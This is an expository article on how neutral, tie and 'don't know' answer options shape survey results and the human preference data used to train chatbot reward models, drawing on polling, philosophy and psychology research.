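# What a neutral or indifferent option does to human moral and preference feedback

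## What a neutral answer can mean and how it becomes data

A neutral option is an answer that lets the respondent avoid choosing a side, such as "no preference", "neither agree nor disagree", "equally good", "don't know" or "flip a coin". Neutral options appear in opinion polls, in psychological studies of moral dilemmas, and in the comparisons that AI developers collect from people to train chatbots. Whoever writes the question decides whether to offer one, and whoever analyses the replies decides how to count it. Both decisions change the totals, and sometimes which side appears to have the majority.

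Suppose a town has money for one project. The council asks residents whether it should build a playground (A) or keep the library open in the evenings (B), and adds a third box marked "no preference". Six residents tick the third box.

- One values the two projects equally. A single extra swing in the playground would settle it for her. This is indifference.
- A father of a toddler and a teenager badly wants both projects and feels torn. This is ambivalence: strong reasons on both sides that pull against each other.
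- A retired teacher has thought about it calmly and ranks neither project above the other, but would not call them equal. An extra swing changes nothing. This is incomparability.
- A man who moved to the town last week has no opinion.
- A woman on the fourth page of a long form ticks the box because it is the quickest way to the end. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort.
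- A shopkeeper objects to the question. He thinks the council can afford both projects and should stop setting parents against readers.

The council sees six identical ticks.

Researchers have found several of these states behind real neutral answers. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let’s not be indifferent about robots*, asked 39 people to rate words from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). "Robot" averaged 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10, which looks like the same lukewarm attitude. In the main experiment, 45 other participants again rated the two words alike on the single scale but reported far more inner conflict about robots. One remedy is to ask about the good and the bad separately. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* gives the usual index for combining the two ratings, which is their average minus the gap between them. Someone who rates robots 6 for positivity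 and 6 for negativity scores 6 on the index, and someone who rates staplers 2 and 2 scores 2, though both would probably mark the middle of a single scale.

A neutral answer can also mean that the person has no opinion. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) concluded from follow-up questions that most of the midpoint answers they probed were disguised "don't knows". *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gathers other explanations from psychology, philosophy and economics: the two options may seem too alike to separate, each may be better on some features and worse on others, both may be too poor to endorse, or both may be too attractive to give up. In moral cases, people may also be unwilling to "play god". Someone who dislikes both options can therefore give the same neutral answer as someone who likes both, which is awkward for anyone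 collecting preferences.

### The small-improvement test

Ambivalence concerns feelings and incomparability concerns ranking, so a person can feel torn between two options yet judge one slightly better, or be unable to rank them without feeling any distress. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) illustrates the second case with a sharp, full-bodied cup of coffee and a soothing, fragrant cup of jasmine tea. The drinker judges that neither tastes better. If the tea is then made slightly more fragrant, the drinker agrees that it tastes better than the first tea, but may still judge that neither it nor the coffee tastes better than the other. If so, the coffee and the first tea were not equal, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other.

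Chang sets out the general form, writing A+ for a slightly improved A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the same reasoning about preferences back to the 1950s. (Philosophers often use "incommensurable" for options that fail to rank in this way.)

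One objection is that one career may really be better, or the two may be equal, and the chooser just can't tell. Chang uses the drinks to answer this. People can be mistaken about which career would suit them, but it is hard to overrule them on which of two drinks tastes better to them. Other philosophers attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that the lawyer's life is better. Chang concludes instead that the two drinks can be compared, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par".

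Some reject incomparability of value altogether. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) shows that, given some plausible background assumptions, anyone who accepts incomparability must give up at least one of two attractive principles about gambles. The first is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other gamble's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

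A survey designer does not need to settle most of this dispute. Whether a neutral answer comes from parity, vagueness, ignorance or strict incomparability, the respondent will still give it after one option is made slightly better. A respondent who is exactly indifferent will instead choose the improved option.

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, ran the test on people they recruited online. Some compared careers at two law firms, and others compared a career as a lawyer with one as an artist. The experimenters then added two extra days of holiday to one option. Only 9.8% of those who had been neutral between the law firms stayed neutral, and about 85% moved to the firm with the extra days, whereas 78.6% of those who had been neutral between lawyer and artist stayed neutral. A second pair of comparisons, between two fitness clubs and between sport and an evening with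 friends, showed a similar but weaker contrast.

The gap is large, though the lawyer-artist result rests on 42 people, of whom 33 stayed neutral. Messerli and Reuter also asked whether a legal career with the extra holidays was better than the same career without them, and only 20 of the 33 agreed. The other 13 may have thought the bonus too small to count, or may have stopped paying attention. So just under half of the original 42 satisfied every step of the argument.

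That last check is worth copying because a neutral answer that persists after the council promises an extra swing does not prove incomparability. The newcomer with no opinion and the woman rushing to the end of the form would also stay neutral. Asking whether the playground is better with the swing than without it should at least identify the woman who is rushing.

People are also often simply indifferent. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most subjects behaved roughly like textbook preference maximizers, and their preferences typically included more than three genuine indifferences. Treating every neutral answer as a hidden preference would misrepresent what these people prefer.

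### What the designer can offer

The design of the form determines which of the six residents the council can tell apart. A forced choice offers only the two sides, so all six must tick one or leave the question blank, and the council can't distinguish their ticks from those of neighbours with firm views. Survey researchers would call the newcomer's tick a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question.

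A rating scale that runs from "strongly prefer the playground" to "strongly prefer the library" often has a middle option. It suits residents who are indifferent, but others will also choose it when no other answer fits them better. A no-opinion option is a "don't know" box separate from the scale. It gives a newcomer who has no opinion an accurate answer, but it also gives a resident in a hurry another quick way to avoid the question.

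In side-by-side comparisons, such as those between two chatbot replies, the neutral options are usually buttons. A tie button records a judgement that the two items are equally good or too close to call. An abstain button records that the person could not or would not compare them. If there is a tie button but no abstain button, the teacher, the newcomer and the shopkeeper can stay neutral only by saying the items are equal, which they don't believe.

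The wording of a neutral option matters as much as the number of options. A box marked "both projects deserve the money" or "I don't know enough to say" would show why residents were neutral, as well as how many were. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) took dilemmas about which of two patients should receive a kidney and added a third answer for indecision, such as flipping a coin. A coin flip is a procedure rather than a reason, and not everyone who is neutral will accept it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that tossing a coin seems suitable for someone who can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona, but wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Someone in the student's position might refuse the coin and pick a side, and the data would then show a preference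 he doesn't have.

### Dropping, splitting or keeping the neutral answers

Suppose 100 residents reply to the council. Forty choose the playground, 30 choose the library and 30 tick "no preference".

Suppose 100 people vote, with 40 choosing a playground, 30 choosing the alternative and 30 answering neutral. If the analyst drops the neutral answers, the playground has 40 of 70 votes, or 57%. If the analyst splits each neutral answer evenly between the two sides, the playground has 55 of 100. If the analyst reports neutrality as a third outcome, the playground leads with 40 of 100 but has no majority.

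If the council had forced a choice, the playground could have received anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the 30 neutral residents chose. If a fraction s of them had picked the playground, its share would have been 40 + 30s percent. Splitting the neutral answers evenly gives the forced-choice result only if s is one half. Dropping them gives it only if s is 4/7, which means that the neutral residents would have divided exactly as the decided ones did. The 40/30/30 count doesn't rule out a forced-choice win for the library, which would happen if fewer than 10 of the 30 chose the playground.

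McElfresh and colleagues give a small invented example in which adding a neutral option changes the winner. When sixteen people must choose between X and Y, X wins by 10 to 6. When the same survey includes a neutral option, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Splitting those seven votes evenly makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5. If everyone who picked X or Y in the second survey made the same choice in the first, six of the seven undecided people chose X when forced to choose. The researchers then ran a real comparison in which one group could answer that they were undecided and another had to choose. Neither dropping the undecided answers nor splitting them evenly reproduced the forced group's vote shares.

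Within a single pair, dropping and splitting always give the same leader and differ only in the size of the lead. That difference matters when comparing several pairs. Suppose the council also asks about a bus shelter and a bench, and 20 residents choose the shelter, 10 the bench and 70 neither. Splitting gives the shelter 55%, the same as the playground. Dropping gives it 67%, which makes the shelter look like the more decisive favourite even though most residents had no preference between it and the bench.

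### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Chatbot training uses the same arithmetic. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Engineers use many of these marks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

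To get from marked pairs to scores, engineers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. With r_A and r_B for the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 gives A and B each a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 1 gives A about 73%. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that B wins. The two chances add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the probability of a neutral answer is always zero.

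An analyst must therefore drop or convert neutral answers before training. With the council's figures, dropping them gives a margin of 0.29 (the logarithm of 40/30) and splitting them gives 0.20. A forced choice could have produced anything from −0.41 to 0.85. Engineers can split ties by recording each one as half a win for each item, or as a win for one of them picked at random, and either method amounts to using balanced labels. Balanced labels produce the same margin of 0 whether a hundred people all find two responses equally good or divide 50 to 50 in bitter disagreement.

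Incomparability fits a reward model even less well, as the small-improvement test shows. Suppose the model gives the coffee and the tea the same score. If the tea is improved, its score must rise, so it now outscores the coffee. No assignment of single numbers can represent a drinker who remains neutral between the coffee and the improved tea. Wang makes the general point that a single reward function presupposes completeness, the axiom that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Scoring each objective separately, and listing the options that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another, does not identify incomparability either, because the list can contain equal pairs, incomparable pairs and pairs in which one option is plainly preferred.

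The error hardly matters for a very small improvement, because a tiny margin moves the predicted chance only a little above 50%. But the neutral zone can be wide. When Messerli and Reuter asked people who were neutral between careers in law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would tip them towards one, the average answer was about nine.

Many pairs in real training data are close to even. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the person has in mind, the other asks what kind of programme, and the labeller had to pick one as better. Ten reward models that another team trained on the dataset gave the pair an average margin of 0.0027, which puts the predicted chance of either response winning within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%.

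Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on such pairs without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula, so it can't represent a neutral answer either. Statisticians have had versions of the formula that allow ties since the 1960s. But according to Liu and colleagues, conventional preference datasets contain no ties, because labellers had to pick a winner for every pair.

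## Opinion polls with and without a middle option

Pollsters have compared questions with and without a neutral option since at least the 1940s. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly divide a sample into two halves and ask both the same question, but offer the neutral option to only one. Because the split is random, a difference in the totals that is too large for chance must come from the wording.

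Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the best-known of these experiments in the United States and collected them in a 1981 book. One question asked whether marijuana laws should be more strict or less strict, and half the sample was also offered the option of keeping them "the same as now". Another asked whether the US gave too much or too little foreign aid, with or without "the right amount". A third asked people whether they were on the left or the right in politics, with or without "middle of the road". Interviewers recorded a middle answer if someone volunteered it, so the versions without a middle option were not quite forced choices. *Middle alternatives revisited* recounts that more people still chose the middle when the question mentioned it. The effect was strongest among people with weak feelings about the issue.

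### Does the middle change the balance?

Researchers agree that offering a middle option leads more people to choose it, but they disagree about whether it changes the split among those who still pick a side. Suppose 100 people who must choose a side on marijuana laws split 60 to 40 in favour of stricter ones, and 30 of them would take a middle option if it were offered. If 18 of those 30 come from the stricter side and 12 from the other, the remaining 70 split 42 to 28, which is still 60% to 40%. If 25 come from the stricter side and 5 from the other, the remaining 70 split 35 to 35, and there is no longer a majority for stricter laws.

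Schuman and Presser found little evidence that offering a middle option shifts the balance between the two sides. The option seemed to draw from both sides in proportion to their size, and Ayidiya and McClendon got similar results in 1990 when they repeated the experiments by mail. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) reported six split-ballot tests in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, and George Bishop published another series in 1987. In both series, the middle option changed the split between the sides and how answers correlated with people's backgrounds, but the changes were modest and had no consistent direction.

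These results conflict less than they seem to. With 500 people taking sides in each half of a sample, chance alone can make the split between the sides differ by about six percentage points from one half to the other. An experiment of that size will often miss a small shift and occasionally find one that isn't real. Offering a middle option therefore probably won't overturn a 70% majority among people who take sides, but it may overturn a lead of three or four points.

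Removing the middle option may shift answers unevenly because some of the people who would choose it are ambivalent rather than indifferent. Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, argued that without a middle option, indifferent people will split roughly evenly between the two sides, while ambivalent people will tend to disagree because their irritation at having to choose brings negative thoughts to mind. Removing the middle should therefore inflate the negative answers. The paper cites earlier work in which the middle option drew more answers from the negative side than from the positive side.

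*One size doesn't fit all* (Johns, 2005) examined who chooses the middle of the agree-disagree scales common in British polling, and how those people answer when there is no middle option. On a five-point scale, 26.6% chose "neither", according to figures from that work reported in *Rating scales with or without a midpoint* (Chyung, 2025). On a four-point scale, most of that group seems to have moved to plain "agree" and "disagree". The totals can't show which version is more accurate. Johns thought the middle attracted both people who had no basis for choosing a side and a "silent minority" who were hiding an unpopular view. Forcing the first group to choose adds noise, while forcing the second may reveal what they really think.

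A split ballot compares different groups of people, so it can't show how one person's answer changes when the middle option is removed. *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) used data in which 1,606 Americans answered personality statements twice, once with "neither agree nor disagree" and once without. More than 90% of the people who chose the neutral answer chose "agree" or "disagree" when it was unavailable, and fewer than 10% chose one of the "strongly" answers. They divided unevenly between the two sides, and on traits where most people described themselves favourably, such as the ability to cope with problems, they tended to do the same.

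That counts against splitting neutral answers evenly between the two sides, and gives some support for dropping them instead. But the statements were about the respondents themselves, and people often describe themselves in flattering terms. Opinions about foreign aid may not follow the same pattern.

### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic evidence for non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

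Instability alone proves little, because people do change their minds. But if opinions had been drifting, the 1956 answers should have matched the 1958 answers better than the 1960 answers, since opinions had two more years to change by 1960. They matched both about equally well. On one question, about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers looked much like what would come from a mixture of people who never changed sides and people who answered at random each time. The interviewers had told everyone that they might not have an opinion on every issue, so the people who seemed to be guessing had passed up a chance to say they had none.

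Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers even from people with stable opinions. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. On their account, many of the people Converse thought were guessing were closer to being ambivalent than to having no opinion.

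Some poll answers can't reflect an opinion the person already held. When Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion on it. Later work cited in *Middle alternatives revisited* found that people who say they are interested in politics are the most likely to do this, perhaps because they feel they ought to have a view.

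Random answers pull a forced choice towards an even split. Suppose a share p of the people with real opinions support a policy, and a share n of the whole sample has no opinion and guesses. The poll will then show support of

(1 − n) × p + n / 2

If 30% of respondents have no opinion and their guesses split evenly, a poll will show 64% in favour when 70% of the people with opinions are in favour. Evenly split guesses can shrink a majority but can't reverse it, while guesses that lean one way can, for example if people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. The same arithmetic applies to any forced comparison, including those AI developers use.

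### Satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a different account in 1991, based on satisficing. He built on the idea that answering a question properly takes four steps. For the foreign aid question, a respondent has to:

1. understand what the question means by foreign aid;
2. search memory for relevant facts and feelings;
3. combine them into a judgement;
4. match that judgement to one of the answers on offer.

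A respondent who is satisficing weakly goes through all four steps but puts less effort into the second and third, search and judgement, perhaps by taking the first answer that seems reasonable or by agreeing with the statement. A respondent who is satisficing strongly skips those two steps and looks for an answer that seems easy to defend. They might say "don't know", favour keeping things as they are, give every item the same rating, or choose at random.

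According to Krosnick, this is more likely when the question is hard, or when the respondent is less able or less motivated to do the mental work. Neutral answers should therefore be more common on complicated questions, among people with less schooling, and towards the end of a long questionnaire.

Velez and Ashworth (2007), in *The Impact of Item Readability on the Endorsement of the Midpoint Response*, found a pattern that fits the first condition. They compared 115 items from the annual staff surveys of a large American financial company, where nearly everyone should have had opinions about their own job. On average, 19% of answers were at the midpoint. Items got more midpoint answers if they demanded a higher reading level (a correlation of 0.25) or if seven survey experts had judged them less clear (0.26). These correlations account for only 6% or 7% of the variation between items,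 and they don't show whether staff were saving effort or didn't understand the question.

Whether a poll should offer a neutral option depends on why people choose it. If they are saving effort (satisficing), most have a view they would give if pressed, and removing the option reveals it. If they have no view (a non-attitude), removing the option makes them guess.

### Who takes "don't know"

Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested the two accounts in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. The results were consistent with satisficing. People were more likely to choose a no-opinion option if they had less education, put little effort into the interview, or answered in secret instead of aloud. They were also more likely to choose it on questions that came later in the survey.

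The researchers then checked whether a no-opinion option improved the remaining answers. If it removes people who would otherwise guess, those answers should be more consistent over time and more sensitive to changes in the question that ought to matter. The researchers found neither improvement and concluded that the option reduces the number of answers without improving their quality. Many polling organizations now leave it out.

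In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, and a random half could also answer "don't know". The half without that option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. In the other half, 15% of answers were "don't know" or a skip. The rate was 38.5% on the estate tax and 20% on a cut in capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6% to 13% on the other six policies. People who got at most one of five political knowledge questions right used the "don't know" option about twice as often as those who got four or five right.

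Non-attitudes and satisficing both predict that last result, since people who know little about politics may have no opinion or may lack the patience to work one out. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore looked at three other measures.

Average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when people could say "don't know", and three of the eight questions lost their majority. Most respondents who had to pick a side wanted to abolish the estate tax, but "don't know" was the most common answer among those who were offered it. Most of the fall in average support occurred simply because people who said "don't know" no longer counted as supporters. If they had come proportionally from supporters and opponents, average support would have fallen to about 57%.

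The second was the balance among people who took a side. It moved by an average of one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. The largest shift, three points on COVID vaccine mandates, just passed the usual test of statistical significance, but one such result among eight questions is not surprising. For the public as a whole, satisficing theory fits the results well, because leaving out the middle option barely changed which side was ahead or by how much.

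Among the least informed 18% of respondents, however, the balance among those who took a side was further from even when they had the middle option, by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. The balance in the best-informed group hardly changed on these issues. Guessing by the least informed when they had no middle option would produce this pattern. But they showed no shift in the predicted direction on capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates.

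Random guessing may not explain all of the estate tax result either. Among the least informed people who took a side, 39% wanted to keep the tax when "don't know" was available, and close to half did when it wasn't. About nine in ten of the group would have had to guess for random guessing alone to produce a ten-point shift. Some of the shift may be due to chance, because the estimate for such a small group is imprecise. Or people who knew nothing about the tax may have leaned towards keeping it.

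These shifts matter most when a pollster compares groups. On the infrastructure bill and on abortion, including a "don't know" option changed which group seemed more supportive, the best-informed or the least informed.

The third measure was confidence. People who answered despite having a "don't know" option were surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as a sign that the option screens out people without opinions. But the option would also screen out people with a weak but real preference, so this result doesn't separate the two accounts as cleanly as they suggest. One respondent who said "don't know" about the estate tax early on was later asked the same question without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

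### Offering the middle and "don't know" together

A questionnaire can include both a middle option and a "don't know" option, and people with no opinion may choose either. Some early split-ballot tests found slightly fewer "don't knows" when the question had a middle option. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the drop averaged about two percentage points, too small to be statistically significant.

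A survey at an Austrian university tested a middle option and a "don't know" option, separately and together. The 1,282 students who completed it rated 20 aspects of student participation on scales from "very satisfied" to "not satisfied at all". Each student was randomly assigned a scale with neither option, only the middle option, only "don't know", or both. Students who had only the middle option used it for about seven of the 20 items, while those who also had "don't know" used the middle option for about four. But adding the middle option to a scale that already had "don't know" reduced "don't know" answers by only one to three percentage points.

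So many of the people who chose the middle option preferred to say "don't know" once they could, while few of those who said "don't know" wanted a middle option. Students who had not voted in student elections, and so presumably knew less about the subject, moved out of the middle more than those who had. The next section covers what people said when researchers asked them directly what they meant by a middle answer.

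The Austrian survey also bears on the dispute about balance. When the analysis left out the neutral answers, offering "don't know" made no significant difference to the remaining answers on two of the three groups of questions. Offering a middle option raised the share of "very satisfied" answers and lowered the share of dissatisfied ones on two of the three, the direction Weijters and colleagues predicted. The students who took part were a small fraction of the 17,491 the university emailed, and those who finish a survey about student participation may know more about the subject than most.

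A no-opinion option can also draw mainly from one side. In Johns's figures, reported by Chyung, 7% of people chose "no opinion" when it was added to a four-point scale, and "agree" was 10.5 points lower than on the scale without it. The other three answers were slightly higher. Chyung suspects that some of the extra agreement on the scale without "no opinion" was politeness.

### Whether to offer a neutral option

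The case for leaving out a neutral option is partly practical. In the online experiment above, offering "don't know" lost the researchers 15% of their answers and hardly changed the overall balance. A neutral option can also hide opinions that people are embarrassed to give. Adam Berinsky found in 2004 that "don't know" let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration. Kankaraš and Capecchi found that the neutral answer was least informative on the scales for honesty and agreeableness, which ask whether people lie, cheat or start arguments. They suspect that some respondents used it to avoid answering.

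Offering a middle option can improve the quality of survey data. *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data* (O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, 2000) analysed a 1992 European experiment on attitudes to science and technology, and found that a middle option reduced random error in the answers without changing their validity. This is some of the better evidence against the view that people choose the middle only out of laziness. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) drew on six telephone surveys and found that forcing people to pick a side harmed the data on some kinds of question, including those where the natural middle answer was "about equally".

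Kankaraš and Capecchi found a smaller benefit from a neutral answer among 2,970 British and American respondents, some of whom used five-point scales and others four-point scales. The usual index of how consistently people answer related items, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.83 with the neutral answer and 0.82 without. The share of variation that one underlying trait could account for was 39.3% with it and 36.4% without. These gains may come from having an extra answer rather than a neutral one, since adding any answer tends to improve both measures. Consistency is also an imperfect guide to the quality of answers, because someone who chooses the middle answer for every item is perfectly consistent.

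Johns proposed offering a middle option on obscure subjects, where many people have no basis for a choice, and omitting it on controversial ones, where people may use it to hide an unpopular view. The estate tax results support the first half of that advice, and Berinsky's support the second. The advice is harder to apply when a subject is both technical and controversial, because a forced choice will collect guesses from some people and honest answers from others, and the two can't be told apart in the totals.

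For obscure subjects, offering a separate "don't know" seems better than offering a middle option alone, because so many people in the Austrian survey left the middle once they could choose "don't know". Letting people skip the question doesn't work as a replacement online, because almost nobody skipped. Asking people how sure they are helps a little, but they tend to overstate their certainty. Even on the estate tax, 79% of those who gave an answer in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey said they were fairly or extremely sure of it.

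## What people who choose the middle mean

A split-ballot experiment shows how many people choose the middle option when it is offered, but not what they mean by it. Several research teams have asked people who chose it what they meant.

For *Middle alternatives revisited*, Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people in Britain face to face in spring 2008. Each person answered one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweigh the dangers. The researchers picked these subjects because they expected many people to have no opinion on them. Interviewers gave each person a card with five answers, and the middle one was "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" or its equivalent. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded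 it if someone said it.

Anyone who chose the middle then heard a follow-up question, which asked which of these best described why:

- "I don't really have an opinion on this issue"
- "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue"
- neither of the above.

About two thirds of the people who chose the middle option on the Commission and on nanotechnology said they had no opinion, as did 53% on GM food. Most of those who picked "neither of the above" explained, in their own words, something like "I don't know" or that they lacked information. Including those answers, the share with no opinion was 79% for the Commission, 84% for nanotechnology and 69% for GM food. Only 13% to 26% actually held a middle opinion.

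Counting these hidden "don't knows" as "don't know" answers reduces the share of people in the middle about the Commission from 30% to about 5%. It raises the "don't know" share from 29% to 52%.

The researchers also modelled satisfaction with the Commission before and after this recoding. In the original data, men were significantly more positive about the Commission than women, as were people with more interest in politics than those with less. After recoding, neither difference was significant. This is partly because recoding cut the sample from 735 to 479 people, which made the estimates less precise. The estimate for political interest hardly changed (0.12 before, 0.11 after). The estimate for men fell from 0.30 to 0.18, which looks more like a real change, though the standard errors of 0.14 and 0.17 are too large to be sure.

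### Embarrassment or laziness

If people chose the middle to save effort, as the satisficing account holds, those least interested in a subject should do it most. The researchers compared people who openly said "don't know" with people who hid it by choosing the middle. On the Commission, 30% of those who said it openly were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 46% of those who hid it. On GM food, 24% of those who said it openly were interested in science, compared with 36% of those who hid it. The difference on nanotechnology was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

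The researchers think people with no opinion choose the middle out of embarrassment. Someone who follows politics feels they ought to have a view on the European Commission, and "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" lets them avoid admitting to an interviewer that they don't. The answer is also true, since a person with no opinion is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

This is good evidence about who hides a "don't know", but it doesn't show that satisficing is rare. The comparison covers only people who said they had no opinion, and someone in a hurry could also find "I don't really have an opinion" a convenient answer to the follow-up. None of the three statements fit ambivalence well. A person who saw strong arguments on both sides of GM food had to describe their opinion as "right in the middle" or explain it to the interviewer.

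In October 2008, the researchers tried to fix this by printing "don't know" on the card, using a new sample of about 2,100 people, but it didn't work. On the Commission, 24% chose the middle with "don't know" on the card and 25% without it. Printing the option raised the share who said "don't know" to 31%, compared with 24% without it, but the extra people seem to have come from those who would otherwise have taken a side. On GM food, printing "don't know" made no clear difference to how many people gave either answer.

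Unlike the British respondents, many of the Austrian students described earlier stopped choosing the middle once they could choose "don't know". The students filled in the survey by themselves, while the British respondents spoke to an interviewer. Embarrassment could explain the different results, but the surveys also covered different topics and different groups of people.

### Reasons in people's own words

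In *Reasons for choosing the midpoint in response scales*, Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019) asked people who chose the middle to explain why in their own words. In September 2018, they had 9,056 members of an online panel in Sweden rate policy proposals from "very bad" to "very good", including proposals to increase the number of wolves in Sweden and to raise unemployment benefits. Coders sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, and one answer could count under several.

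| Reason for choosing the middle | More wolves | Higher unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sees arguments on both sides | 18% | 28% |
| Wants things to stay as they are | 24% | 19% |
| Lacks knowledge | 44% | 30% |
| Has no opinion | 14% | 5% |
| Finds the issue unimportant | 17% | 17% |
| Is in favour or against after all | 3% | 16% |
| Doesn't know why | 4% | 1% |

These figures are for people who were not offered a "don't know" option. Lindgren and colleagues count only the top two reasons as true middle positions. Of the people who chose the middle, 27% gave only those reasons on wolves and 35% on benefits.

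Adding a "don't know" option helped somewhat. On the wolf question, 16% of respondents used it, and the share of respondents choosing the middle fell from 41% to about 28%. Among those who still chose the middle, the share who gave only acceptable reasons rose to 35% on wolves and 46% on benefits. But 36% of those who still chose the middle on wolves wrote that they lacked knowledge, even though they could have clicked "don't know".

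In May 2019, the team asked people at every point on the scale to explain their answers to the wolf question. When there was no "don't know" option, 48% of those in the middle mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4% at any other point. So people who feel they know too little do tend to choose the middle. The share who are ambivalent is less certain. Only 5% of those in the middle on wolves counted as ambivalent, against 18% in the first study, but the team had revised its coding categories between the two.

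Written reasons probably understate satisficing as well, since few people will admit that they just wanted to finish. They may also miss confusion, because someone with clear views may choose the middle when an item is hard to read. In the staff surveys that Velez and Ashworth analysed, long words seem to have caused the difficulty, rather than long sentences. The share of midpoint answers rose with the number of syllables per word (a correlation of 0.22), but its correlation with the number of words per sentence (0.13) was not significant. "I like the kind of work I do" needs about a first-grade reading level, while an item asking whether required "practices and procedures" let staff exceed customers' expectations needs a university level.

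### Asking which way people lean

Pollsters who suspect that people who choose the middle answer may have a hidden preference can ask whether they lean to one side or are genuinely in the middle. Wang and Krosnick tested this follow-up in their telephone surveys, on questions whose middle answer was "neither good nor bad". It improved the quality of the data, but the improvement was only borderline significant.

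*Middle alternatives revisited* describes an earlier, less encouraging test from 2009, in which Neil Malhotra, Jon Krosnick and Randall Thomas tried follow-up questions on eight attitude measures. Asking people in the middle which way they leaned did not make their answers better predictors of the things they should predict. When the researchers grouped the leaners with people who had weakly taken a side, the measure got worse. They concluded that people who chose the middle belonged there.

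Sturgis and his co-authors object that people in the middle may still have no opinion, because this rules out only that they have a preference and haven't made the effort to work it out. The objection would also explain why the leaning question had so little effect. If seven in ten people in the middle know nothing about the subject, asking which way they lean mostly collects guesses, so it makes sense to ask first whether they have an opinion.

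### Taking the neutral option away

Consumer researchers have studied what people choose when the neutral option is removed. Their experiments concern products and gambles rather than policies, but they are the best evidence on how ambivalent people differ from indifferent ones.

Psychologists draw that distinction a little differently from economists. In *Mixed feelings*, Schneider and Schwarz (2017) attribute a neutral attitude to indifference, which they define as having neither positive nor negative evaluations. An ambivalent person has both and may hold each with great confidence, so ambivalence is not a kind of uncertainty. For example, a woman can be sure that a flat is beautiful and equally sure that it is too far from her work.

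*Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies in which people judged options. Some options had both strong good features and strong bad ones, while others were average on everything. People can give either kind a neutral rating, but removing the neutral answer changed judgements of the mixed options more than judgements of the average ones. It also led people to favour whichever option was better on the more important attribute.

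The proposed mechanism is that people who are torn must resolve their conflict when they can no longer choose the middle option. The simplest way is to let the most important attribute decide and give less weight to the rest. People who are indifferent have no conflict to resolve, so nothing pushes their choices consistently in one direction.

The same 100 people might give a neutral rating to two phones, one ordinary in every way and the other with a superb camera and a terrible battery. If they then had to say whether they like or dislike each phone, the ordinary one should get about 50 likes. The other would get only 30 if 70 of the people care more about the battery than the camera and they all let that preference decide. An analyst who had split the neutral ratings evenly would have been right about the ordinary phone but would have overestimated the other's likes by 20.

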